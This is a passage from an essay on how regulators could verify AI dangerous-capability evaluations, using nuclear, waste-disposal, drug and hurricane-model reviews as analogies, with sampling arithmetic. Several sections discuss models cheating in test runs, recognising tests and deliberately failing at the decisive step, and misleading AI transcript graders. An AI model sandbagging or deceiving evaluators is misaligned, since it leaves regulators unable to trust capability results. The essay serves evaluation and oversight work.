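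A correct overall result can come from errors that cancel out. In the NRC's example, a code accurately predicted the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel while water refilled the core after a large pipe break, but wrongly predicted how much of the core's volume was steam, which strongly affects that temperature. Such a match often means that somebody has tuned the code to fit one experiment. The NRC therefore expects applicants to compare every important measurement with the code's predictions, including those for intermediate quantities.

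The same thing can happen in the intrusion test if the scorer accepts ten runs in which the model cheated and misses ten genuine successes. The total is still 40, so a person who grades all the runs by hand but compares only the totals will find no fault. Comparing the verdicts run by run would reveal the 20 mistakes. If the next model doesn't cheat, the same scorer will still miss genuine successes and so understate the model's ability.

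Each part of the pipeline needs its own check:

- **Scorer.** People grade a set of runs without seeing the scorer's verdicts, and then compare the two. The set should include genuine successes, near misses and cheating.
- **Simulated environment.** A script carries out a known solution to each task. If the script fails, the task is broken, and the model's failures at it mean nothing. A second script that does nothing useful should never receive a success.
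- **Scaffold and tools.** Someone reads transcripts for tools that returned errors, refusals by the model, and shortcuts that avoided the task.
- **Statistics program.** It processes made-up results for which the correct answer is known.

The NRC's rules also require tests to cover the full range of conditions in the accident and to use the same settings as the real calculation. These checks can go wrong if they don't meet similar requirements. A scorer that correctly grades 50 short runs may still fail on long ones. Running a known solution proves little if the script has a faster connection or more permissions than the model had.

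For an integral test, the developer could send 100 scripted runs through the whole pipeline, 30 of them written to complete the intrusion. The final report should show a 30% success rate, with the right 30 runs marked as successes. If it shows 24%, the pipeline has lost a fifth of the successes somewhere. The developer could also run an older model whose success rate on these tasks is well established. This would test whether the prompts and tools let a real model work normally, as well as testing the software.

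Neither type of test fully represents the real target. The NRC requires a scaling analysis to identify how a small test rig differs from a full-size plant and how those differences affect the results. A developer has to make a similar argument about the practice network, which may have 20 machines where a company has 20,000.

### How many records to read

A reviewer who cannot read every transcript can read a random sample. The number needed follows from the chance of missing a fault. If a share p of all records is faulty, one randomly chosen record is sound with probability 1 − p, and n such records are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The reviewer wants this probability to be at most 5%, so that a clean sample would be unlikely if the faulty share were really p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

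n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 5% the result is 58.4, so the reviewer reads 59 records. If all 59 are sound, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the records are faulty. The reviewer needs 29 records for p = 10% and 299 for p = 1%.

The right value of p depends on the margin to the threshold. If the scorer were the only concern, it would take 40 missed successes, or 4.2% of the 960 recorded failures, to reach 8%, and 71 clean records would rule that out. But the better scaffold and the broken runs together already bring the rate to 6.7%, so eight missed successes, or 0.83% of the failures, would be enough to reach 8%. Ruling that out takes 358 clean records. These figures are slightly too high because the formula assumes a very large set of records. With 960 records, about 300 clean ones would be enough instead of 358.

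A random sample of 59 failures would therefore be a poor way to check this scorer. If the scorer misses 20% of successes, ten of the 960 runs it marked as failures are really successes, and the sample has a better than even chance of containing none of them. Giving the scorer 59 runs that are known to be successes is more efficient. If it recognises all of them, it very probably misses fewer than 5% of successes. But the runs must resemble what the model produces, or the result is weak evidence of how the scorer performs in the actual test.

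The formula is valid only if the reviewer chooses the sample at random, after the developer has fixed the list of records, and the reader recognises every fault. If the reader notices only half of the faults, the required number of records for p = 5% rises from 59 to 119. A reviewer who finds a faulty record cannot discard it and keep reading until 59 sound records have accumulated. To allow for one faulty record, the reviewer has to say so at the start and needs a sample of 93 records to support the same statement.

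Faults also cluster. If the 1,000 runs cover ten tasks and one task is broken, all 100 runs of that task are useless. The sample should therefore include runs from each task, and the reviewer should inspect all ten tasks directly.

### Letting AI tools read the transcripts

At 10,000 words each, 358 transcripts contain more than 3.5 million words. AI tools can read far more than people can, and some are built for this purpose, such as Transluce's Docent, which analyses how AI agents behave. Before relying on such a tool, a reviewer needs to know how often it misses a faulty transcript and how often it flags a sound one.

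Suppose ten of the 960 recorded failures are really successes, and a tool detects 90% of these missed successes but also wrongly flags 5% of the other failures. The tool flags nine of the ten and about 48 others. A person then finds the nine by reading about 57 transcripts. With random sampling, they would have to read about 250 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding even one.

The result depends on the 90% figure, so the reviewer has to verify it. Reading the flagged transcripts shows how often the tool raises false alarms, but not how often it misses faults. To measure misses, the reviewer can give the tool transcripts with known faults or read a random sample of those it did not flag. A random sample is weak evidence when faults are rare. If the tool missed one success among the about 900 unflagged transcripts, the reviewer would probably not find it by reading 59 of them.

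An AI tool's error rate for one type of fault may not apply to another. The tool may reliably recognise an error message from a broken network tool but overlook a subtle shortcut. Some of the tested model's own text in the transcripts could also mislead the AI tool.

Using two AI readers helps only if they make different mistakes. Pothon considers two aviation tools independent if they were developed separately or use different technical approaches, and if they share no components such as code libraries. This is his own view, and an aviation software forum that discussed the subject could not agree. By his standard, two prompts to the same AI model are not independent, and neither are two readers built on the same underlying model. If the model under test grades its own transcripts, it may overlook errors it made during the test.

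Aviation's rule about dropped checks also applies to automated transcript review. A tool that reads transcripts alongside people needs only modest evidence that it works. A developer that uses the tool to justify having nobody read the transcripts should publish the tool's error rate for each type of fault and explain how those rates were measured.

### Audits that found faulty tests

Faulty tasks are common even in benchmarks that many developers use. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The audit covered 138 tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

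That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that already looked suspicious. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the full set, and the other 362 tasks may contain more. Selecting tasks this way works well for finding faults that make models look weak, which matter most when a developer argues that its model lacks an ability. It is less suited to finding tasks that are too easy to pass.

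The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training, which can raise their scores. The benchmark therefore had some errors that could raise scores and others that could lower them, so a plausible overall score was not evidence that the errors were small. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

In July 2026 OpenAI audited another set of programming tasks, SWE-bench Pro, and found that about 30% were flawed. The research organisation Epoch AI corrected its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in June 2026. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update dealt with errors in 42% of all problems. The hardest tier has 43 problems in the corrected version, down from 50 at launch.

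None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, so their error rates do not carry over directly to a cyber or biology test. But they had many users who could have noticed the faults, while a developer's private intrusion test may have had no users outside the company. A reviewer should therefore expect some of the tasks in a private test to be faulty and ask how the developer looked for faults.

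Faults this common can be detected by reading a few tasks. If 30% of tasks are flawed, a random sample of nine has a 96% chance of including at least one flawed task. The reader needs enough expertise to recognise the flaw, which for the hardest mathematics problems means a specialist in the subject.

### What the records cannot show

Weak elicitation could hide half of the model's ability even if all 1,000 transcripts were sound and every verdict was correct. At most, the records contain hints that more elicitation effort would help, such as runs that stopped while the model was still making progress, or the same simple mistake repeated across many runs.

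Barnett and Thiergart suggest that, for misuse by people, a developer may be able to justify its elicitation by giving testers more access than an attacker will have. The testers could use a version without safety training and train it further on the task, while the public gets only monitored access. A reviewer can check this by comparing the testers' access with what users will have. The argument fails if someone steals the model, because the thief can then do everything the testers did and keep trying for longer. It also doesn't help with a model that might cause harm by itself, because the testers would then have to find nearly the true limit of its ability.

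The models in *EvalDetectBench* could often recognise when they were being tested. A model that recognises a test could deliberately fail an intrusion by making a plausible mistake at the decisive step, and the transcript could look the same as a genuine failure. A person grading it by hand would agree with the scorer that the run failed.

The model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether it suspected a test. Transluce will be able to read the raw reasoning of some OpenAI models during its assessment. If a reviewer finds statements such as "this looks like a test" in the failed runs, they have a reason to doubt the 4% figure. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the figure is right, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences its actions.

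## Recalculating the result independently

The records show only what happened in the runs the developer chose to make. To learn what different statistics, inputs or software would have produced, someone has to recalculate the results or do new runs. Regulators in other fields do this in several ways, which the table lists roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| What the regulator does | Example | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss |
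|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputes the result from supplied data | US drug review | Wrong counts, unsuitable statistics, doubtful verdicts | Anything left out of the data |
| Reruns the developer's pipeline | The invented intrusion test | A false count, an undisclosed change of version | Faults built into the pipeline |
| Has the developer rerun it with the regulator's inputs | Waste Isolation Pilot Plant | A conclusion that depends on favourable inputs | Faults in the developer's basic assumptions |
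| Sends experts and standard test inputs | Florida's hurricane models | Implausible responses, poor software practice | Faults that the test inputs don't trigger |
| Builds its own model or pipeline | Yucca Mountain, UK AISI's network range | Faults in the developer's tools, missing processes | Errors that both sides share |

### Recomputing from the supplied data

Companies that want to sell a new drug in the United States give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) data on each patient in their main trials, as well as a summary. FDA statisticians can then repeat the company's analysis and try others, for example by changing how the analysis accounts for patients who dropped out.

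Repeating the statistics doesn't test whether the recorded outcomes are correct. This became an issue with RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone that counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths. In 2010 an FDA reviewer read patients' individual case forms and raised reasonable objections to how the trial had classified some events. The FDA restricted the drug that year, partly because of evidence from other trials. It also required an independent group to judge the RECORD events again, which was the only way to settle whether the objections mattered. Specialists at Duke University got results close to the original ones, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of the restrictions.

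In an AI evaluation, a file with one line per run corresponds to the patient data, and the full logs correspond to the case forms. A regulator with only the file can still overturn a conclusion. Suppose the 1,000 intrusion attempts were 100 attempts at each of ten tasks. The model never succeeded at four of the tasks, and it succeeded 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 and 18 times at the others. The total is 40 successes, so the overall rate is still 4%.

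The developer's interval of 3.0% to 5.4% treats the 1,000 runs as independent. If the claim is about intrusion in general, the sample size is ten tasks, and the regulator can recalculate the interval from their success rates without running the model. Those rates have a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 1.9 points, and the usual multiplier for ten observations is 2.26. The new interval runs from 0% to about 8.2%, which includes the 8% threshold. This interval is approximate because there are only ten tasks and their rates are very uneven, but the developer can no longer claim that its data rule out a rate of 8%.

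### Rerunning the developer's pipeline

To rerun the pipeline, the regulator needs access to the same model version, and it needs the scaffold, practice network and scorer in a form that works on its own computers. This is easier if the developer and regulator use the same framework, because the regulator then has less software to adapt and fewer chances to change the test by accident. UK AISI, for example, writes its tests in Inspect, an open-source framework it created to handle prompts, scaffolds and grading.

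Suppose the regulator can run the invented test only ten times and sees two successes. That is a rate of 20%, but ten runs are too few to be sure that the true rate differs from the reported 4%. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in ten independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰, and the chance of exactly one is 10p(1 − p)⁹. At p = 4% these are 66.5% and 27.7%, which leaves a 5.8% chance of two or more.

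| True success rate | Chance of two or more successes in ten runs | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6% | 66% |
| 8% | 19% | 43% |
| 12% | 34% | 28% |
| 20% | 62% | 11% |

Two successes in ten runs give the regulator reason to doubt the developer's figure, but they don't refute it. If the regulator ran this check on 17 accurate evaluations with a true rate of 4%, it would expect about one to produce two or more successes by chance. The 95% interval for the result is 2.5% to 56%, which includes both the developer's figure and the threshold. A reassuring result of no successes would be even weaker evidence, because it would occur 28% of the time even if the true rate were 12%.

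A standard calculation shows how many runs would separate 4% from 12%. The regulator accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a true rate of 4%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 12%. With the normal approximation, the required number is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.04 × 0.96) + 0.842 × √(0.12 × 0.88)) / 0.08]² ≈ 55.5,

or 56 runs. The approximation is poor when successes are rare. The exact probabilities show that with 56 runs the regulator would have to see at least six successes before rejecting 4%, and would then detect a rate of 12% only 68% of the time. It needs 65 runs, with the same cut-off of six, to reach 80%.

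The regulator should fix the number of runs and the cut-off before it starts. If it stops as soon as the results look bad, it will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time. It should also leave the first two successes out of the new count, because they prompted the second test.

Rejecting a true rate of 4% doesn't show that the model is above the threshold, since six successes in 65 runs are also compatible with a true rate of 5%. But the developer has to show that the rate is below 8%. If the true rate is 4%, a regulator relying only on its own runs would need about 234 of them to show that it is below 8%, by the same approximation. A small rerun is more practical for checking that the pipeline behaves as described. If the model version, prompts, tool errors and typical run length all match the developer's records, the regulator has some reason to rely on the original 1,000 runs for the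 rate.

### Changing the inputs: the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

An exact rerun repeats the developer's choices, including bad ones. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a developer, the Department of Energy (DOE), repeat its calculation with the EPA's choices instead. The DOE wanted to bury military waste contaminated with plutonium at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, 655 metres underground in the salt beds of New Mexico, and had to estimate how much radioactivity could escape over 10,000 years. It was most likely to escape if people one day drilled into the site by accident.

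According to its *Parameter Justification Report* (1998), the EPA first singled out input values that could affect the result and had no supporting data, did not match the DOE's own database, or looked questionable. Its *Overview of Major Performance Assessment Issues* (1998) puts the number of questioned values at 58. The DOE resolved many of them by supplying more documents, which left 24, or about 1.5% of all the inputs.

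EPA rules allow the agency to require an independent computer simulation. In April 1997 it directed the DOE to run one with the EPA's values for the disputed inputs, using the same codes and sampling method. The DOE also corrected errors in its codes, including some it had found while answering the EPA's questions. One code had used the wrong solubilities for several radioactive elements. The DOE then made 300 new calculations with both the EPA's values and the corrected codes, so the test measured their combined effect.

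The table compares the average results. The unit is a legal measure of released radioactivity.

| Chance that releases exceed the amount shown | DOE's original inputs | EPA's inputs | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.058 | 0.130 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 10 |

The EPA's inputs roughly doubled the calculated releases, but they stayed far below the limits. The agency concluded that the original assessment was an acceptable basis for a decision and that the DOE did not need to prepare a new one. The Federal Register (1998) published the certification in May 1998, with a section on the test.

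The EPA lowered the solubilities of most of the radioactive elements because it thought the DOE had overestimated some of them by a factor of ten. That change alone would have reduced the releases, so not all of the EPA's changes made the result worse.

The EPA also allowed for the possibility that an old borehole would become much less permeable than the DOE had assumed. In the simulation, the tighter borehole trapped gas, so the pressure in the store exceeded 8 megapascals more often. At that pressure, a new borehole can bring loose waste to the surface. A reviewer who had judged each change by whether it sounded cautious would have expected the wrong result, because a tighter borehole sounds safer.

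The EPA called the test independent, although the DOE ran it with the DOE's own codes. Only the choice of inputs was independent, so the test could not expose a fault in the basic assumptions about how waste escapes. An outside panel had found the DOE's model of loose waste inadequate, though it considered the results reasonable. The EPA therefore made separate calculations with deliberately unfavourable assumptions and found that the DOE's model overestimated releases of loose waste. The EPA also did its own modelling of how radioactive material moves in groundwater.

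The EPA used the method again when it recertified the store, and had the DOE prepare a second assessment with corrected codes or changed inputs. EPA (2025) compares the releases from three versions of the assessment at the legal limits and lists the code versions the agency has approved.

An AI regulator could send a developer a similar list of changes: allow the model twice as much text per attempt, use a corrected scorer, replace two broken tasks and add a better search tool. The developer would make all the changes in the same set of runs, as the DOE did. The regulator would not need a copy of the pipeline, but because the developer would still control the runs, the regulator would need someone to watch the work or check the logs afterwards.

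### Standard inputs for secret models

Florida reviews hurricane models that their owners will not hand over. Insurers use these computer simulations to justify their prices, and most of them belong to private companies. A commission created by law in 1995 decides which models are accurate or reliable enough, and an insurer that uses one in a price filing may not adjust it. Insurance Journal lists seven suppliers whose models the state currently accepts.

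The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) describes how the commission reviews a company's hurricane model. The company submits documents, and the commission identifies gaps. A team of experts then inspects the model at the company's premises, and the company revises its submission before the commission votes. The team's eleven members specialise in meteorology, statistics, building damage, insurance mathematics and computing. The *Professional Team Report* (2025) records that the team spent three days at Florida International University in May 2025 inspecting version 8.3 of one model.

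Florida law exempts trade secrets from the usual rules on public records and open meetings so that companies will show the commission everything. The commission discusses trade secrets in closed sessions, which it must record. AI developers also object to disclosing trade secrets, and Florida's rules let reviewers see such secrets while keeping them from competitors.

Every company also has to run its model on standard inputs and report the results on standard forms. One form covers a single hypothetical storm, and another uses a set of hypothetical storms to show how strongly the losses depend on each input. Other forms compare the model's output with actual insurance claims or list the expected losses for each postal district. Because every company uses the same inputs and forms, the reviewers can compare models whose code they may not copy.

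One group of tests checks whether the results make sense in relation to each other. A policy under which the customer pays more of the damage, for example, should not cost the insurer more. Such a test is useful even if nobody knows the correct loss. The invented intrusion test could face similar checks:

- Giving the model a valid password should raise its success rate.
- Removing its main network tool should lower it.
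- Doubling the permitted length of each attempt should not make it less successful, apart from chance.

If a password makes no difference, something in the pipeline is probably broken, or the model is not trying. The regulator could bring the passwords and a few unseen tasks to the developer's offices, so the developer could not prepare for them.

Florida's method has two weaknesses as a model for AI. Companies that model hurricanes can test their simulations against past storms, but there is no record of past AI-led catastrophes to test an evaluation against. The process also relies on scarce specialists. In November 2025, five of the commission's twelve seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer design, so the commission depended heavily on its inspection team for that knowledge.

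Florida also has its own public hurricane model, which the insurance regulator may use to review companies' price filings under section 627.06281 of the Florida Statutes. The public model must pass the same review as the private ones, and the regulator must stop using it if the commission finds it unreliable.

### A separate model for Yucca Mountain

The NRC went further at Yucca Mountain, building its own simulation of the whole store years before the DOE applied for a licence. It developed the simulation, called the Total-system Performance Assessment (TPA) code, with help from the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, a research centre in San Antonio. NRC's *Knowledge Management Roadmap of the Regulatory Development and Safety Review* traces the work back to a first demonstration in 1992.

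The code simulates how water moves through the mountain. One module estimates how much rain enters the rock, and others estimate how much drips onto the waste containers, how fast the containers corrode and how much radioactive material dissolves. Further modules calculate how that material moves through the rock to wells and the dose to people who use the water. Separate modules cover earthquakes, moving faults and volcanic eruptions. The code draws uncertain inputs at random and repeats the calculation many times, which is possible because each module is much simpler than a detailed scientific model of the same process.

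A regulator's own model also needs review. *External Peer Review of the Total-System Performance Assessment Version 3.2 Code* (Weldy, Wittmeyer and Turner, 2000) describes how eight outside experts examined the TPA. The organisers sent more than 120 letters asking for nominations and excluded anyone who had worked for the DOE on the project. Partly because of that exclusion, five of the eight came from outside the United States. Each expert wrote a separate report, and nobody tried to produce a consensus.

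The experts generally considered the code suitable for reviewing the DOE's application. Robert Kelly, a corrosion specialist, called the work on the containers "one of the most noteworthy achievements in corrosion engineering in the last 50 years". But he worried that it used a few years of data to predict corrosion over tens of thousands of years.

The experts' main technical complaint was that the code largely ignored how heat, water, rock movement and chemistry affect one another. Ghislain de Marsily, a hydrologist, thought the groundwater data were too weak to support the code's groundwater model. He recommended a simpler model in which all the contaminated water reaches a community well with little or no delay. Kelly and de Marsily thought the factors for dripping water had no scientific defence, but the geochemist Gérald Ouzounian found the underlying idea attractive.

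Most of the other criticism concerned documentation. Several experts arrived with doubts about the code's scientific basis, but staff presentations largely removed them. The written material had therefore failed to explain sound work. De Marsily also asked why the NRC had developed its code under less strict quality controls than it required of the DOE.

The TPA was most useful for deciding what the NRC should ask about. Before the application arrived, the DOE had agreed to supply further information on 293 points. NRC staff ranked these by their possible effect on the estimated risk, using what they had learned from the TPA and other analyses. They rated 41 highly significant, 92 medium and 160 low. The top group included corrosion of the containers, the movement of radioactive material in groundwater and the chance of a volcanic eruption. Under the later review plan, staff were to concentrate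 on the parts of the DOE's model that mattered most to risk. The NRC built a second tool for the period before the store closes. *Tools and Guidance for Independently Evaluating the Safety* describes it as combining methods from the chemical industry and reactor safety.

The DOE applied in 2008 and asked to withdraw its application in 2010. After a court ordered the NRC to resume its work, the staff completed their safety evaluation in January 2015. By then, the TPA had shaped questions and research for more than a decade, whether or not its dose estimates were right.

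A simple AI counterpart might consist of 20 intrusion tasks and a basic scaffold that the regulator wrote. The success rate on these tasks would not be directly comparable with the developer's 4%, but the regulator could learn whether the result depends most on the scaffold, the number of attempts or the choice of target, and question the developer about that factor.

### Confirmatory analysis of reactors

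The NRC also keeps its own computer codes and test equipment for reactors. *Thermal-Hydraulic Five-Year Research Plan* (Taylor, 1996), by the NRC's then senior manager, James Taylor, cites a 1974 law that requires the agency to be able to make independent analyses. Under the plan, the NRC maintained test rigs at three American universities, partly so that it could check an applicant's design by experiment.

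One example is the NRC's review of the AP600, a reactor that Westinghouse designed to cool itself after an accident largely by gravity and natural circulation, without powered pumps. Existing computer codes were written when reactors were different, so a second calculation with one of them would have had little value by itself. The NRC paid for its own experiments at several scales, used the measurements to improve its codes, and judged the company's design, tests and analysis against them. It certified the design in 1999, so the independent work confirmed the application in the broad sense that it revealed no fault the NRC considered disqualifying.

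Taylor acknowledged that the NRC's codes were 20 to 30 years old, ran slowly and often needed a user to intervene during a calculation. Programmers had patched them repeatedly to cover new designs. Funding had fallen after an earlier rule change, and until shortly before the plan, the NRC had little or no ability to do such analyses with its own staff. Taylor proposed merging four overlapping codes into one.

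AI evaluation tools become outdated much faster. If a regulator leaves a good scaffold unchanged for two years, its results may mainly reflect the scaffold's age. The NRC's experience also suggests that a regulator should choose new tests after seeing what is new about the system. For a model with a new kind of memory, for example, the most useful independent work might be ten long tasks that depend on memory, rather than 1,000 repetitions of the old test.

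### UK AISI's network range

The UK government already has its own evaluation pipeline. UK AISI runs a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. It published further results from the same network in May.

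UK AISI owns the network and decides what counts as success, so it can test models from several companies in the same way. A developer also cannot tune its scaffold to tasks it does not know. A single genuine success is enough to disprove a claim that a model cannot carry out such an attack at all.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If three succeed, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Counting how many of the 32 steps each attempt completed gives more information than recording a pass or fail, especially for models that never finish. But the count can mislead if one hard step blocks all the later ones, because a model that stops at step 12 may be able to do most of the steps after it.

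The range has no active defenders who might notice the intruder and respond, so success there doesn't prove that the model could take over a well-defended company. Weak elicitation can also make a capable model fail, so a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

UK AISI has said that the science is too young for dangerous-capability evaluations to certify a system as safe. It described a plan to start with quick automated tests and add manual work by experts when the results are worrying or surprising. This saves effort, but the institute acknowledged that it is still unclear whether the quick tests miss dangerous abilities. A regulator can check for this by occasionally giving the full expert test to a model that the quick tests have cleared.

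### Software that nobody can fully verify

A regulator's own pipeline is also software, and nobody can test it on every possible run. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has the same problem with the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. It expects two kinds of evidence. The first, production excellence, shows that the supplier specified, wrote and tested the software to a high standard. The second, independent confidence-building measures, comes from checks on the finished product by people who did not make it. If the production evidence has gaps, the operator has to add measures that address them.

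The computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B power station, which opened in 1995, went through both kinds of check. Besides the supplier's own testing, independent specialists analysed the source code mathematically, compared it with the program installed in the system, and ran many simulated emergencies.

Evidence of how a product was made and independent tests of that product compensate for each other's limits. Good working practice makes errors less likely but cannot show that the final product has none. Independent tests examine the product itself, though they cover only a small share of the situations it could face. For the scorer in the intrusion test, evidence of how it was made would include its written specification, change history and the developer's test results. An outside team could test it independently by writing its own difficult cases and checking that the installed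 scorer matches the reviewed code.

This approach suits a regulator that lacks the resources to build a separate pipeline or rerun the evaluation hundreds of times. It gives the regulator confidence in the tools but does not produce a second estimate of what the model can do.

### When two results agree and both are wrong

Agreement between two models is convincing only if they would not contain the same error. That is hard to arrange. The TPA, for example, used some of the DOE's data and assumptions, and Brian Thompson, one of the eight experts, wanted the NRC to state which of these its staff had checked. Weldy and colleagues report that several experts advised the NRC to draw up its own lists of the processes that could affect the store and of the radioactive substances to track, without relying on the DOE's. If the NRC and the DOE had left out the same process, their results could have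 agreed closely and both been too low.

Separate teams can also make the same mistakes without sharing anything. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each version. Most versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because some cases were difficult for everyone.

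A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer's result is seriously wrong. It builds a second pipeline that would expose 90% of serious errors and would always agree with a correct result. If the two agree, the chance that the result is wrong falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%.

Now suppose half of the possible errors would affect both pipelines, so the second one cannot reveal them. The probability that an error goes unnoticed is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%, and agreement between the pipelines reduces the chance of a wrong result only to about 12%.

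AI pipelines can share errors if they use the same scaffold, benchmark or AI grader. A regulator cannot change every part of the pipeline, so it should focus on changing the parts that determine the result. In the intrusion test, those were elicitation and the scaffold, so testing a new scaffold in the developer's network would be a better check than testing the developer's scaffold in a new network. When the regulator reports that the two results agree, it should also list what the pipelines have in common.

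If the results differ, the regulator can swap one part at a time to find the cause. De Marsily recommended a similar comparison for the TPA, in which the NRC would run its own code and the DOE's on inputs that were as similar as possible. Any remaining difference would come from the codes.

Checking a model against reality gives stronger evidence than checking it against another model. Barry Brady, another of the experts, suggested applying the TPA to the Peña Blanca uranium deposit in Mexico, where radioactive material has moved naturally through rock and scientists can measure how far it went. An AI regulator can do something similar on a small scale by testing its pipeline with an older model whose abilities are well known from actual use. But a new model that recognises both the original pipeline and the regulator's as tests, and deliberately fails, would score equally low on both, however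 different their software.

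## Replacing complex analysis with bounds and safety margins

A second pipeline can share the first one's errors, and somebody has to review it too. A developer can sometimes avoid both problems with a bounding analysis, which replaces uncertain quantities with deliberately unfavourable values. If the result is still within the limit, the reviewer does not need to know the true values. A reviewer should ask for a bounding analysis when the result is far from the limit, or when the developer can accept treating its model as if it had already crossed the limit.

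### Two routes for a loss-of-coolant accident

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and a reactor loses water faster than its normal systems can replace it. US rules offer two ways to calculate whether the emergency cooling system would keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200 °F.

The older route, from 1974, is Appendix K of the NRC's reactor rules, which prescribes a deliberately pessimistic calculation. Applicants must assume, for example, that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than a 1971 industry standard predicts. Originally, they also had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe broke. These assumptions should make the calculated temperature higher than the real one, but the applicant does not have to say by how much.

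The NRC added the second route in 1988. The applicant calculates what would realistically happen (a "best estimate") and how wrong that estimate could be. The rule in the eCFR requires "a high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits. The NRC treated 95% as high enough when it explained the change in the Federal Register (1988). Kloos and Pointner (2016), in *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*, give a nearly identical criterion, a limit of 1,200 °C that must be met with a probability of at least 95%.

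| | Appendix K | Best estimate with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant does | Uses the prescribed assumptions and formulas | Compares the code with experiments, and estimates the uncertainty from the code and its inputs |
| What the reviewer checks | The prescribed features are present, and the result is demonstrably pessimistic | The model is realistic, and the uncertainty estimate covers every important source |
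| What the result means | The real temperature should be lower, by an unknown amount | The temperature stays within the limit with a stated probability |

Industry wanted the second route because the first restricted how plants could operate. By 1988, research had shown that real temperatures would be much lower than those calculated under Appendix K. The NRC estimated that running at 5% more power would be worth between $18 million and $127 million to a plant. Westinghouse, which had designed 47 of the operating reactors, said loss-of-coolant calculations limited the operation of most of them.

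One commenter objected that the NRC was changing the rule only to save money, and that there was nothing wrong with large safety margins. The NRC replied that margins exist to cover uncertainty and should shrink as uncertainty does. It added that unnecessary margins use up resources that could improve safety elsewhere. It also said a large pipe break was so unlikely that the choice of method would hardly affect the risk to the public.

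Realistic analysis requires more work from the reviewer. The NRC expected to spend about one staff-year reviewing each general model, and then only a short time reviewing each plant. It also developed its own method for estimating uncertainty, partly to audit what companies submitted.

The NRC let companies keep using the pessimistic calculation in Appendix K indefinitely, so a plant that had enough margin under it never had to pay for the realistic one. An AI regulator could give developers the same choice.

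The NRC has continued to make its rules less pessimistic. NRC's *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50* describes a 1999 proposal to relax the 102% assumption, which companies wanted because they could now measure reactor power more accurately. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, would let companies follow requirements that vary with the size of a pipe break. They would still have to show a 95% probability of meeting the criteria for breaks up to a set size. The requirements would be looser for larger breaks, which the NRC expects less than once in 100,000 years of operation. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency's chairman wanted to remove "unnecessary conservatism" and have a final version ready for the commission around the end of 2026 or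 early 2027.

### Wilks' method

A best-estimate calculation has many uncertain inputs, so the applicant needs to know the range of possible outcomes. Thousands of runs with random inputs would show this range, but for a long time reactor codes were too slow for that. Another approach was to build a fast approximation of the code, but *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* explains that this needed more runs as the number of uncertain inputs grew. Many applicants therefore turned to a theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks.

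The applicant gives each uncertain input a range and says how likely each value is. It then runs the code 59 times, drawing a new random value for every input each time. If the highest temperature from these runs is within the limit, the applicant can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible outcomes are too.

The number 59 comes from the same arithmetic as the sample of 59 transcripts. If only 95% of possible outcomes were within the limit, 59 random runs would all be within it 4.8% of the time. The method needs no more runs for 50 uncertain inputs than for five, which explains much of its appeal.

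The method can overestimate. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) tested it on a standard bell curve, where the correct answer is known. The true 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the average, but the method gave 2.313, which is about 41% too high. A plant close to its limit could fail the test for this reason alone. An applicant can reduce the overestimate by making 93 runs and using the second-highest result, which gives the same level of confidence.

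### Zero successes in 59 AI runs

The same arithmetic applies when an AI model fails every time. If a model fails all 59 attempts at a task, the reviewer can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 5%. The table shows the limit for other numbers of attempts.

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate consistent with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |
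| 299 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

In the invented example, a developer whose model never succeeds would need only 36 runs to show that its success rate is below the 8% threshold. The reviewer could read all 36 transcripts, which would be impractical with 1,000.

If the 8% is instead the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 20 attempts, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.42%. The developer would then need 719 failures in a row.

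To support a conclusion about intrusion in general, the developer would also have to draw its tasks at random from a complete list of relevant intrusions, and nobody has one.

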